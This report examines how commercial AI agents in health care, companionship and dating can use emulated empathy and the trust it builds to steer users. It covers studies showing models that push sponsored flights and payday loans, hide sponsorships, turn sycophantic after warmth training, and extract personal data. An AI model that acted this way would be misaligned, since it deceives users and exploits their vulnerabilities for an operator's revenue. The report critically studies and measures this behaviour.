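# Manipulative persuasion by commercial AI agents in health care and dating

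## What commercial AI agents are, how they earn, and what counts as manipulation

A commercial AI agent is a conversational AI system run by a business that profits when the user buys something, keeps talking or discloses more. Many of these systems write warmly and attentively and remember earlier conversations. People ask them about symptoms, talk through a bad week with them, use them to polish a dating profile, and sometimes treat them as romantic partners. Persuasion by such an agent is manipulative when it bypasses the user's judgement and uses the trust built in these conversations to bring about purchases, longer use or choices against the user's interest.

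In an invented example, a woman who has slept badly since her divorce tells a wellness chatbot about it over several evenings. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting and that she has been carrying a lot alone. On the fourth evening, she asks whether anything might help. The chatbot answers that many people in her position have found relief with a certain magnesium drink, that she deserves one good night, and that it can put the drink in her basket now. The drink's maker pays the company behind the chatbot for every sale. The chatbot does not mention the payment, or that a doctor could offer her an established treatment for insomnia instead.

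Every sentence the woman read may have been true. Several parties were involved in the conversation, though she thought she was dealing with only one. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us*, make the general point that human–machine interaction always includes a third actor, the people or organisations that develop the machine. The operator is the company that deploys a language model in a product and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. The drink is a sponsored product because the seller pays. The sympathetic sentences are emulated empathy, language that expresses understanding and concern whether or not the system feels them. Steering is any attempt by the system, open or covert, to move the user towards an option that someone chose in advance.

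### The kinds of agent

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions on any subject and increasingly carry out tasks. Their makers do not sell them as confidants, but these systems have no fixed role, and users drift between roles without noticing. Manzini and colleagues describe a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and, in the same conversation, discloses something private in the hope of emotional support. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes. Of these, 54% said they used ChatGPT most, and 1% said Character.AI, which offers conversations with AI characters.

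Health and therapy chatbots explain symptoms, test results and treatments, or lead the user through exercises from talking therapy. Companion apps offer AI characters as friends, partners or confidants. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) sorts them by the need they serve: friendship and validation (Replika in Western markets, XiaoIce in China), sexual connection (Candy.AI), and mourning, where "griefbots" imitate a dead relative's way of speaking. Dating-app assistants mediate between people by rewriting profiles, drafting opening messages and suggesting whom to meet. Shopping agents compare products and may place the order. These categories overlap. Snapchat, for instance, put its chatbot My AI among the friends in users' contact lists.

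People became attached to conversational programs before there was an industry selling them. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented ELIZA, a program that kept a conversation going with open-ended prompts such as "Tell me more about that." Figueroa recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary knew no person was on the other end but still asked him to leave the room so that she could type in private, which surprised him. ELIZA was not built to sell anything, whereas today, in Figueroa's view, an industry has organised its business models around this response. Yearsley, an entrepreneur working on agents that form more human-like relationships, also warned in *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans* against systems whose primary goals are addiction, clicks and consumption.

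### How many people use them for personal matters

Americans now commonly use chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 use them for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 18% to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% had used them for health information in the past year. SSRS, whose panel supplied most of KFF's respondents, puts use for mental health information or advice at 16%.

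Some users consult a chatbot instead of a doctor. In Gallup data from late 2025, 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information said that it had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Gallup projects this to about 14 million adults, though nobody knows how many of the skipped visits were necessary.

Emotional use is less common, and the estimates depend heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice in February 2026, and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that the share for emotional support was twice as high among adults under 30. Rainie and Husser's much larger figure of 27% of adult internet users counts anyone who used a chatbot in the past six months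 for any of seven social or emotional purposes, including amusement.

Among that 27%, though, 39% have told a chatbot things they would not tell other people, and 31% consider it a friend, according to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which summarizes the same survey. The 31% figure is uncertain, because only 17% of the same respondents chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when they could also choose "just a tool" or "mostly a tool" with some friendly conversation.

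Estimates of romantic AI use are the least settled. Gizmodo compared two surveys. In one, by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, 33% of Generation Z reported romantic interactions with AI. In the other, of 2,000 adults under 40, 1% said they had an AI companion. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports on a third survey, of 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly chatted with an AI romantic companion. The surveys measured different things, from any romantic interaction to regular chats to having a companion, which probably explains much of the spread. In Rainie and Husser's data, 9% of the social and emotional users had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months, or about 2.4% of adult internet users. The safest estimate for all adults seems to be a few percent, with a higher share among young adults.

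### What each source of income rewards

A **subscription** brings in the same amount however long the user talks, while every message adds to the operator's computing bill. The operator therefore has an incentive to secure the first payment and each renewal. In a companion app, renewal depends on the user's attachment. net.wars' *Intimacy capitalism* (2026) describes a service that ends the relationship when the customer stops paying, and compares the company's power to that of a spirit medium over a bereaved client. In therapy, the operator may lose a subscriber when treatment works, since a patient who recovers may cancel. Still, the subscriber is the operator's customer, and no outside seller needs to influence the advice.

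The push for the first payment can come very early. Figueroa recounts a test of Replika by the legal scholar Claire Boine, who had set her character to be a friend. Within three minutes of downloading the app, and after sixteen messages, she received one saying that the character missed her and offering a selfie. The app then displayed a blurred, sexually suggestive image and invited her to subscribe to see it clearly. This is one user's experience of one version of Replika.

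**In-app purchases**, such as extra images, outfits or gifts for a character, have no monthly limit. Companies can earn more by prompting users often for small purchases and, above all, from the few users who spend heavily. Figueroa mentions a widely reported case in which a woman discovered that her husband had spent $10,000 on purchases for a virtual girlfriend. The case shows how high spending can go, but not how often it gets that high.

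**Advertising** pays companies for users' attention and for knowledge of what they might want. Longer conversations leave room for more advertisements, and more candid ones make advertisements easier to target. A search engine or social network has to infer a good deal about a person from clicks, whereas Figueroa points out that the content of a chat is already in plain text. An advertisement can appear beside the conversation, visibly separate, or in the reply itself, where it can sound like a friend's suggestion. Figueroa objects mainly to the second kind. Advertising is no longer confined to small apps, since ChatGPT now carries it.

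**Commission** is the most direct of the five incentives because it pays only when the user acts. The magnesium drink was an example. An operator that collects a fee for each booked consultation has a reason to make its health chatbot recommend one for most symptoms, and an operator that earns commission on sales has a reason to make its shopping agent leave out a cheaper rival. Leaving out the rival works as well as praising the commissioned product, and is harder for the user to notice.

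**Data** is a source of income for some operators, who benefit when users disclose more. They may sell what users confide or use it to train further models. Kikuchi and colleagues note that some platforms have faced scrutiny for doing both with health data. Among people who use chatbots for health, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, and 26% would be not too or not at all comfortable.

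Companies can combine several of these. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* observes that many consumer AI apps make money from engagement, so a user's wish to log off conflicts with the operator's interest. Evidence from the product itself is needed to show that an operator steers users, because the incentive shows only that doing so would be profitable.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

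Much influence is harmless, such as when a nurse or chatbot uses facts to persuade a patient to get vaccinated. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, and treats manipulation as a harmful form of it. The first five rows below follow the study's definitions. The examples are invented.

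| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Influence by relevant facts and reasons that the person can weigh, with the aim in the open | A health chatbot tells a patient how much a drug lowers her risk, lists the side effects, and adds that its operator owns the pharmacy |
| Manipulation | Influence that bypasses or impairs the capacity to reason | A companion character tells a lonely man that he would upgrade tonight if he really cared |
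| Deception | A special case of manipulation: deliberately causing a false belief | A therapy chatbot tells a user that it is a licensed psychologist |
| Coercion | Forcibly restricting the person's options | An app locks a user's therapy diary until she renews |
| Nudging | Changing how options appear while leaving them all open | A health assistant lists the nearest clinic first |
| Dark pattern | A design feature that gets users to act for the firm's benefit against their own intentions | A companion app makes "Stay with Mia" a large button and hides "Cancel" three screens down |

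The term "dark pattern" comes from the study of websites. Researchers quoted by 404 Media describe how designers make one option easy to choose and the alternatives less noticeable. The categories can overlap, since a button that misstates the price is both a dark pattern and a deception. Features are harder to classify in conversation, where the feature may be a sentence. An AI character that says "Don't go!" seems to be expressing a feeling, although the same words in a pop-up would look like a sales device.

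For Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation must be deliberate. This condition is hard to apply to software, because training can produce a chatbot that pleads with users even though no employee wrote the pleas. An easier test is whether the influence engaged the user's judgement or bypassed it, although philosophers disagree about where to draw that line. By this test, the chatbot in the opening example manipulated the woman, because it hid its aim and she could not weigh a payment she did not know about.

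Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm, one of which can apply even if the drink was cheap and she slept a little better. Process harm is the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning. They hold that every manipulative attempt involves it, and that it counts against the attempt even when other considerations outweigh it. Outcome harm is the damage caused by the resulting choice, so it occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person.

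So a conversation can contain manipulation without causing harm. A user who laughs at the companion's guilt trip and closes the app is not harmed, and neither is the woman who slept better. She would have been both manipulated and harmed if she had put off seeing a doctor about a serious illness because the drink seemed to be working. Harm can also occur without manipulation, as when a chatbot presents the evidence for a treatment fairly, the patient weighs it and agrees, and the treatment goes badly.

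In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues used how often the model's messages contained manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. How often the model used these cues did not consistently predict how much participants' beliefs or behaviour changed, so the two harms need to be measured separately.

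## How a caring manner wins trust and personal disclosure

The woman with insomnia had talked to the wellness chatbot on three evenings before it offered her a magnesium drink. By the fourth evening, she had told it about her divorce and was used to its sympathy. Researchers have mostly studied the steps that lead people to this point separately. Human-like cues and simulated empathy lead people to trust a chatbot. People also tell it more when it "confesses" something first. Over weeks, some grow attached to it and begin to act on its advice.

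Experiments support most of these steps individually, but the claim that each step causes the next rests mainly on inference. A trial that randomly assigns people to a warm or a cold chatbot can show that warmth increased trust, disclosure and reliance, but not that trust led to disclosure or that disclosure led to reliance.

### From human-like cues to trust

People follow social rules with machines even when they know that no person is there. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) argues that conversational AI strengthens this habit because it responds to what the user has just written and seems interested. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes how companion apps build on the habit with human-like avatars, customisable personalities and characters that adapt to the user's preferences.

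Li, Luximon and Zhang (2023), in *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism*, tested human-like cues in triage agents, which ask patients about symptoms and direct them to a suitable doctor. Their 103 participants watched videos of a hypothetical patient consulting an agent. The agent's appearance had three levels of human likeness, and its wording was either human-like or machine-like. Human-like wording typically includes greetings, small talk and thanks. Participants rated social presence, the sense that someone is there, at an average of 5.41 with human-like wording and 4.41 with machine-like wording. Appearance made less difference, with averages of 5.19 for the most human-like appearance and 4.72 for the least.

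Li and colleagues then modelled how the ratings were related. A coefficient of 0 means no relation, and one near 1 or −1 means a close relation. Viewers who felt more social presence had fewer privacy concerns (−0.375) and more trust (0.265), and those with more trust were much more willing to disclose information (0.675). But the experiment varied only the cues, and nobody disclosed anything to the agent. The same viewers rated both their trust and their willingness to disclose, so some of the relation may come from people who gave high marks to everything.

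Empathic replies also raise trust. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) showed people screens from a medical agent that had a real human face, a cartoon face or an abstract icon, with and without an empathic reply. A more human-like appearance and empathy each increased trust and willingness to use the agent, and each strengthened the other's effect. The eye-tracking data showed no matching combined effect on where people looked. Participants saw static screens and held no conversation, so the result concerns first impressions. Ouyang and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Seitz, in which empathic wording made a medical chatbot seem warmer and therefore more trustworthy, but less so when users found the empathy inauthentic.

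A confident tone seems to matter less than a caring one. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 adults to judge 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Five of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants generally found the chatbot confident whether its phrasing was firm or tentative, and the phrasing had little influence on their reactions. Accuracy had the largest effect. Trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the answer was wrong. Even so, 36% agreed that the wrong answer about the headache was accurate, and 27% agreed with the wrong one about chest pain.

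In the same study, disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. The study is weak evidence about any single feature, because the researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and they classified the answers themselves without a clinician. Still, it gives little reason to think that a line such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" protects a user who already trusts the chatbot.

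### Why people confide in a chatbot

People disclose some personal information to AI agents without being persuaded. Grohol describes an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people reported more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress to a computer agent than to a human interviewer, and concealed less. They knew the agent was a machine. Grohol attributes the greater openness to people having much less fear of judgement and embarrassment with a machine, which can benefit someone with a stigmatised condition.

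A chatbot can encourage users to disclose more by appearing to disclose something itself. People tend to confide in someone who has confided in them. In *Dialoging Resonance*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 372 people to chatbots that made small talk about films and COVID-19 and then recommended a film or a way to relieve anxiety. One version gave only supposed facts about itself, another added opinions, and a third also added emotions, such as being too scared to watch horror films. A fourth matched the user's level of disclosure.

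Users of the consistently emotional version disclosed more deeply in return, found the chatbot warmer and were more inclined to accept its recommendation. This experiment comes closest to the opening example because the chatbot offered sympathy and confidences before making a suggestion. But it predates today's language models, relied largely on prewritten lines and took about half an hour per person. The chatbot's confidences were also fictional, including its claim to have watched a horror film.

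*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews experiments in which a chatbot's self-disclosure increased users' own disclosure or satisfaction, and notes that the benefits depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure was relevant and seemed appropriate. A modern chatbot can fit its supposed experience to the user's problem much more easily than a scripted one could.

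In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to ordinary chatbots or to chatbots designed to collect personal information, and measured what they revealed. Some of the collecting chatbots asked openly, some gave a useful answer first, and some offered empathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality. The collecting chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than the ordinary ones. The empathic version was especially effective at doing so without raising concern, since users rated its privacy risk almost as low as an ordinary chatbot's.

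This is stronger evidence than a stated willingness to disclose. Users received the empathy, the stories and the promise of confidentiality together, so the effect of empathy alone is unknown. But the evidence does show that people's sense of risk is a poor guide to how much a friendly system gets them to disclose.

### Memory, attachment and reliance on advice

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may win more trust, though the direct test of memory gave this idea only limited support. Neacșu (2026, *AI in Psychotherapy*) argues in a narrative review that constant availability makes the system seem reliable, personalised answers make the user feel known, and repeated contact creates familiarity, which becomes trust. People also form bonds with each other under these conditions. The argument is an inference from attachment theory.

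That test was part of two trials by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers steered a language model by altering its internal activity to set how strongly it behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user, on a scale from −1 to +1. The model was cold and formal at the low end, while at the high end it used humour, simulated emotion, claimed experiences of its own and gradually disclosed more about itself.

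In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked with one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional topics or UK policy debates, and to a model with or without access to their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Participants noticed when the model had access to their chat history, rating how much it remembered at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 when it had no access. Yet memory had mostly null effects on attachment and only slightly increased how much people saw the model as a friend. Among people whose model had no memory, relationship-seeking versions still seemed more personalised, by 13.2 points. So a caring manner can make users feel known even when the system has kept nothing about them. Memory may be more useful to a commercial agent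 for storing what people confide for later use than for building attachment.

Familiarity can even make people less comfortable sharing emotions with a chatbot. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), a chatbot presented itself over two sessions as either a stranger or a familiar partner. People felt more comfortable sharing emotions with the "stranger", but only when it asked about emotions in the first session. With the familiar chatbot, it helped to start with facts and discuss feelings later.

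The relationship-seeking manner had clearer effects than memory. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, Kirk and colleagues found these average differences on 100-point scales:

| What participants reported | Difference with relationship-seeking models |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Reliance, including acting on the model's advice | +2.7 points |
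| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 points |
| Finding the model helpful | +0.2 points (no significant difference) |

The reliance result is the best experimental evidence here that a caring manner makes people more willing to follow advice, but the effect is small. The topic of conversation mattered more. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap between the two groups in comfort with disclosure grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth. All these measures are self-reports, and none involved a product.

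Attachment has four signs, according to the HBS AI Institute's summary of a working paper by Julian De Freitas: wanting to stay close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort under stress, and drawing enough security from them to cope with the world. In one study he cites, Replika users rated themselves as closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. These users had chosen a companion app, so most people might not react the same way. De Freitas adds that companions seem to need care themselves, which matters when a user tries to leave.

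In the trial, attachment and enjoyment diverged. Relationship-seeking models' lead in how engaging participants found them fell from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session. Sadness at the end of conversations increased, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, a possible sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional.

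Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about 0.5, and the most intense version put people off. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already closer to the peak than to neutral.

A more human-like product does not always produce more attachment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Text users also disclosed more.

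Fang and colleagues also found that people who talked about personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. This seems to contradict Kirk and colleagues, but Kirk and colleagues compared emotional topics with policy debates. The increases they reported were in reliance, disclosure and feeling understood, while Fang and colleagues measured distress at separation and a felt need for the chatbot.

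Heavier users in the OpenAI and MIT trial were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and socialized less with other people. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or something else could explain the fall. Dependence was low for most people, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week.

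### What warmth does to accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that a warm system's advice is often worse than a plain system's, which makes trust in the warm system more of a problem. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told a language model to rewrite them with more empathy and validation but keep the facts unchanged. They then trained five models on the warmer replies and compared each with its original version.

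The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, using questions with checkable answers. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. This is a large increase, since the original models got only 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task.

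The gap depended on what the user disclosed. It widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what the user already believes.

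Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' lower accuracy. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so training itself was not the cause. Warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. All but the smallest warm model also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests would probably miss the problem.

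Asking a model to be warm in the system prompt, without retraining it, produced a similar but smaller and less consistent loss. This matters for commercial agents because an operator can add such an instruction in a minute.

These findings don't prove that warmth must reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, and the makers of newer models may already train for both. Ibrahim and colleagues' tests also used factual questions, which are easier to score than advice about a marriage, and measured the models' answers, not whether users acted on them. Still, people who say they are sad get worse answers from a warm model, and Denecke and Gabarron's participants often failed to recognise a wrong answer.

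### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and three co-authors, reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube. In a week-long study, people consistently felt less lonely after using the companion. The relief was also greater than people expected.

AI companions reduced loneliness mainly because users felt heard. The chatbot's performance also mattered, but self-disclosure and distraction alone did not account for the effect. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that an ordinary assistant reduced loneliness only slightly, and that instructing a chatbot to be friendly and caring made people feel more heard. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's account of the same research, reports that lonelier people benefited more.

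Lasting benefits are harder to establish. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which people who followed a programme of regular, deep conversations with Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than a control group with access to counselling. The programme also included psychological assessments and other activities, so the conversations may not explain all of the difference.

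Kirk and colleagues found no such gain over four weeks. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood by 2.5 points right after a conversation, but the effect faded, and loneliness, depression and anxiety were no better at the end than with the relationship-avoiding versions. People who discussed emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. The results are compatible if a companion relieves loneliness only briefly, or if it mainly helps people who start out lonely, since Kirk and colleagues studied a sample of the general population.

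Grohol cites a randomised trial in which young adults who used Woebot, a chatbot built for therapy, had fewer depressive symptoms after two weeks than a group that received only information. Across studies of such chatbots, the improvements were small to moderate and the follow-up was short. They may still matter a lot to someone who would otherwise wait months for a psychiatrist. The median wait was 67 days in one US study he cites.

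### Why comfort is easy to exploit, and for whom

Whether people feel heard depends heavily on how a reply is worded, so it is weak evidence that the advice is good and no evidence of who profits from it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking models made people feel much better understood but were no more helpful. Between people, patience and close attention take effort, so they are some evidence that the other person cares. Grohol observes that these qualities are scarce in human relationships because they are hard to provide. A commercial agent can provide them to every user at once, whatever its operator wants from the conversation.

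This is why the same features serve both purposes. A user who admits to heavy drinking because the assistant doesn't judge them also gives the operator a record of it, under terms of service that, as Grohol notes, few users read. A companion that answers at three in the morning reaches people when they have nobody else to ask. Validation calms a frightened user, but it also removes the pushback a therapist or an honest friend would give before a bad decision. An operator cannot protect users simply by removing these features, because an assistant without them did little for loneliness.

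It does not follow that warmth alone sells things. Whether a trusted chatbot can change what people buy needs its own experiments.

The evidence on who is most susceptible is mostly correlational. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who had used companion apps before were more dependent on the chatbot after four weeks. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, so attachment to the chatbot could have produced the trust. People who become attached to others more easily, and people who avoid their own emotions, tended to end up lonelier. Participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender were lonelier and more dependent. This finding is exploratory and deserves a proper test, given how romantic companions are designed.

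Lonely people seem to get the most relief from an AI companion, so they have the most reason to return to it and the most to lose if the operator raises the price or changes the character. People who are sad are also at risk from the drop in accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues measured. Li and colleagues point out that patients have to disclose sensitive information and rely heavily on the advice they get.

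Education may offer less protection than hoped. Denecke and Gabarron found no significant association between trust in the chatbot's medical advice and age, previous use of chatbots for medical advice, or confidence in understanding health information. The sample was small and participants rated their own health literacy, so the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

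## How a seller's aim enters the conversation

The wellness chatbot in the opening example recommended a magnesium drink whose maker pays for every sale. The operator may have told the model to favour the drink, or an advertising system may have inserted the recommendation. Either could have used what the woman had confided about her divorce and her sleep. Or perhaps nobody asked the model to push anything, and its training had rewarded replies like this.

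### Instructions in the system prompt

An operator can steer a model with one sentence in the system prompt. The model receives that sentence along with the user's message and takes both into account in its reply. The operator can switch to another sponsor by editing the sentence, without retraining the model.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models respond to such a sentence. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site, where a customer asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The system prompt read "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines" and named three airlines picked at random. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one from another airline for about half the price. The wording was deliberately mild, so a model could mention the sponsor and still recommend the cheaper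 flight. Two other wordings, including one that asked the model to "guide customers towards purchasing" from sponsors, made no significant difference.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen-3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In the Claude and Gemini families, larger models favoured the customer more than smaller ones did, but in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, they favoured the sponsor more.

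Most models also changed their behaviour when Wu and colleagues told them whose interests to serve, though many still recommended the expensive sponsored flight to some customers when told to consider only the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost every such instruction, frequently more than 90% of the time, even when told to act only for the customer.

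In another test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. All the models sometimes mentioned the sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but on average the models did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus, which did comparatively well in the first test, failed to disclose it nearly every time. The system prompt had not asked for disclosure, so an operator could probably fix much of this by adding a sentence that does.

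The most worrying result concerned payday loans, which are short-term, expensive and aimed at people in financial trouble. A user described having money problems, and the system prompt asked the model to promote payday lenders when doing so was necessary to benefit the user. That condition gave the models an easy reason to refuse. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always refused, but the other nine models in this test suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time.

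*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternative $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with a range from 17% to 81%. A user could nearly eliminate this effect by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Both OpenAI models named a payday lender in every one of 200 replies. A keyword search identified these replies, so warnings against the lenders would also have counted, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare.

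The replication also showed how easily such a test can go wrong. Maier and colleagues first found that models hid the sponsorship only 3% of the time, but the model that graded the replies had also read the tested models' hidden reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure. In the corrected results, the open-weight models hid the sponsorship in 72% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

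Both studies measured what models wrote to invented customers, and the exact rates will date quickly because developers have since released newer models. The differences between models probably matter more, because they show that a developer can train a model to resist an operator's harmful instructions and that many developers had not done so.

Customers may not notice when an agent's steering costs them money. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping agent that buys from the more expensive of two sellers because its company has a deal with that seller. This violates the duty of loyalty that the law imposes on human agents, but the agent seems to have done well because the user still pays less than the maximum they had set.

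Operators can also be open about whom an agent works for. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an advertisement in ChatGPT. These users know that a business sponsors the agent, although they may forget this if the agent is sympathetic enough.

### How much revenue it takes to change the advice

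The conflict between user and seller is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a system scores each possible reply as follows and sends the one with the highest score:

score = user benefit + weight × revenue

The weight is the number of points of user benefit that the system will give up for one more dollar of revenue. The chatbot can suggest either an established insomnia treatment, which earns the operator nothing, or the magnesium drink, which earns it $10. The benefit figures are invented.

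| Remedy | User benefit | Revenue | Score at weight 0.2 | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia course | 8 | $0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Magnesium drink | 3 | $10 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The chatbot recommends the course when the weight is below 0.5 and the drink when it is above 0.5, although nothing about the woman or the remedies has changed. This threshold is the difference in benefit (5 points) divided by the difference in revenue ($10).

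The advice can change even if the operator keeps the weight the same. If the drink's maker raises its commission to $25, the threshold falls to 0.2, so a seller can buy the recommendation from a system that used to give good advice. The threshold is also very low when the products are similar. A second drink with a benefit of 2.9 and the same $10 commission would beat an unsponsored drink with a benefit of 3 at any weight above 0.01. Steering users between similar products does each of them little harm, and they would have trouble noticing it. But the harm can be large in health care, where the best option may be a free one or no product at all.

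Wu and colleagues fitted a similar formula to the models' choices of flight. They measured the company's gain as its profit plus any commission, and the cost to the user as the ticket price divided by the user's wealth, since an extra $700 hurts a poor customer more. The formula also included each model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. It predicted a probability, so the advice shifted gradually instead of flipping at one point.

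Most models had a moderate or strong overall tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. Their recommendations also depended somewhat on the user's wealth, but not consistently on the commission, which ranged from 1% to 20% of the price. So the models seem to have responded mostly to the request to favour a sponsor, rather than to the size of the commission. Wu and colleagues add that some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have raised the rate.

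### Paid messages and the auctions that select them

An advertising system can add a paid message without involving the model that writes the answer. OpenAI says ChatGPT works this way. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the reply while another converts the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find matching ads. A language model also reads the chat and suggests ads. If the advertising system fails, the user still gets the reply.

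The next step is to choose among the candidates. OpenAI introduced per-click bidding in May 2026 (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). According to its help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, it uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also describe the conversations where they think their product is relevant.

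The help page does not give the formula, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by an estimate of relevance, such as the chance that the user will click. Suppose the drink's maker bids $5 per click and the system estimates that 2% of users will click. The drink's score is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. An online sleep clinic bids $3, but the system estimates that 4% will click, so the clinic wins with a score of 0.12. It then pays the lowest price that would have matched the drink's score, 0.10 ÷ 0.04 = $2.50 per click. Because this price depends on the rival's score, the clinic gains little by bidding less than a click is worth to it.

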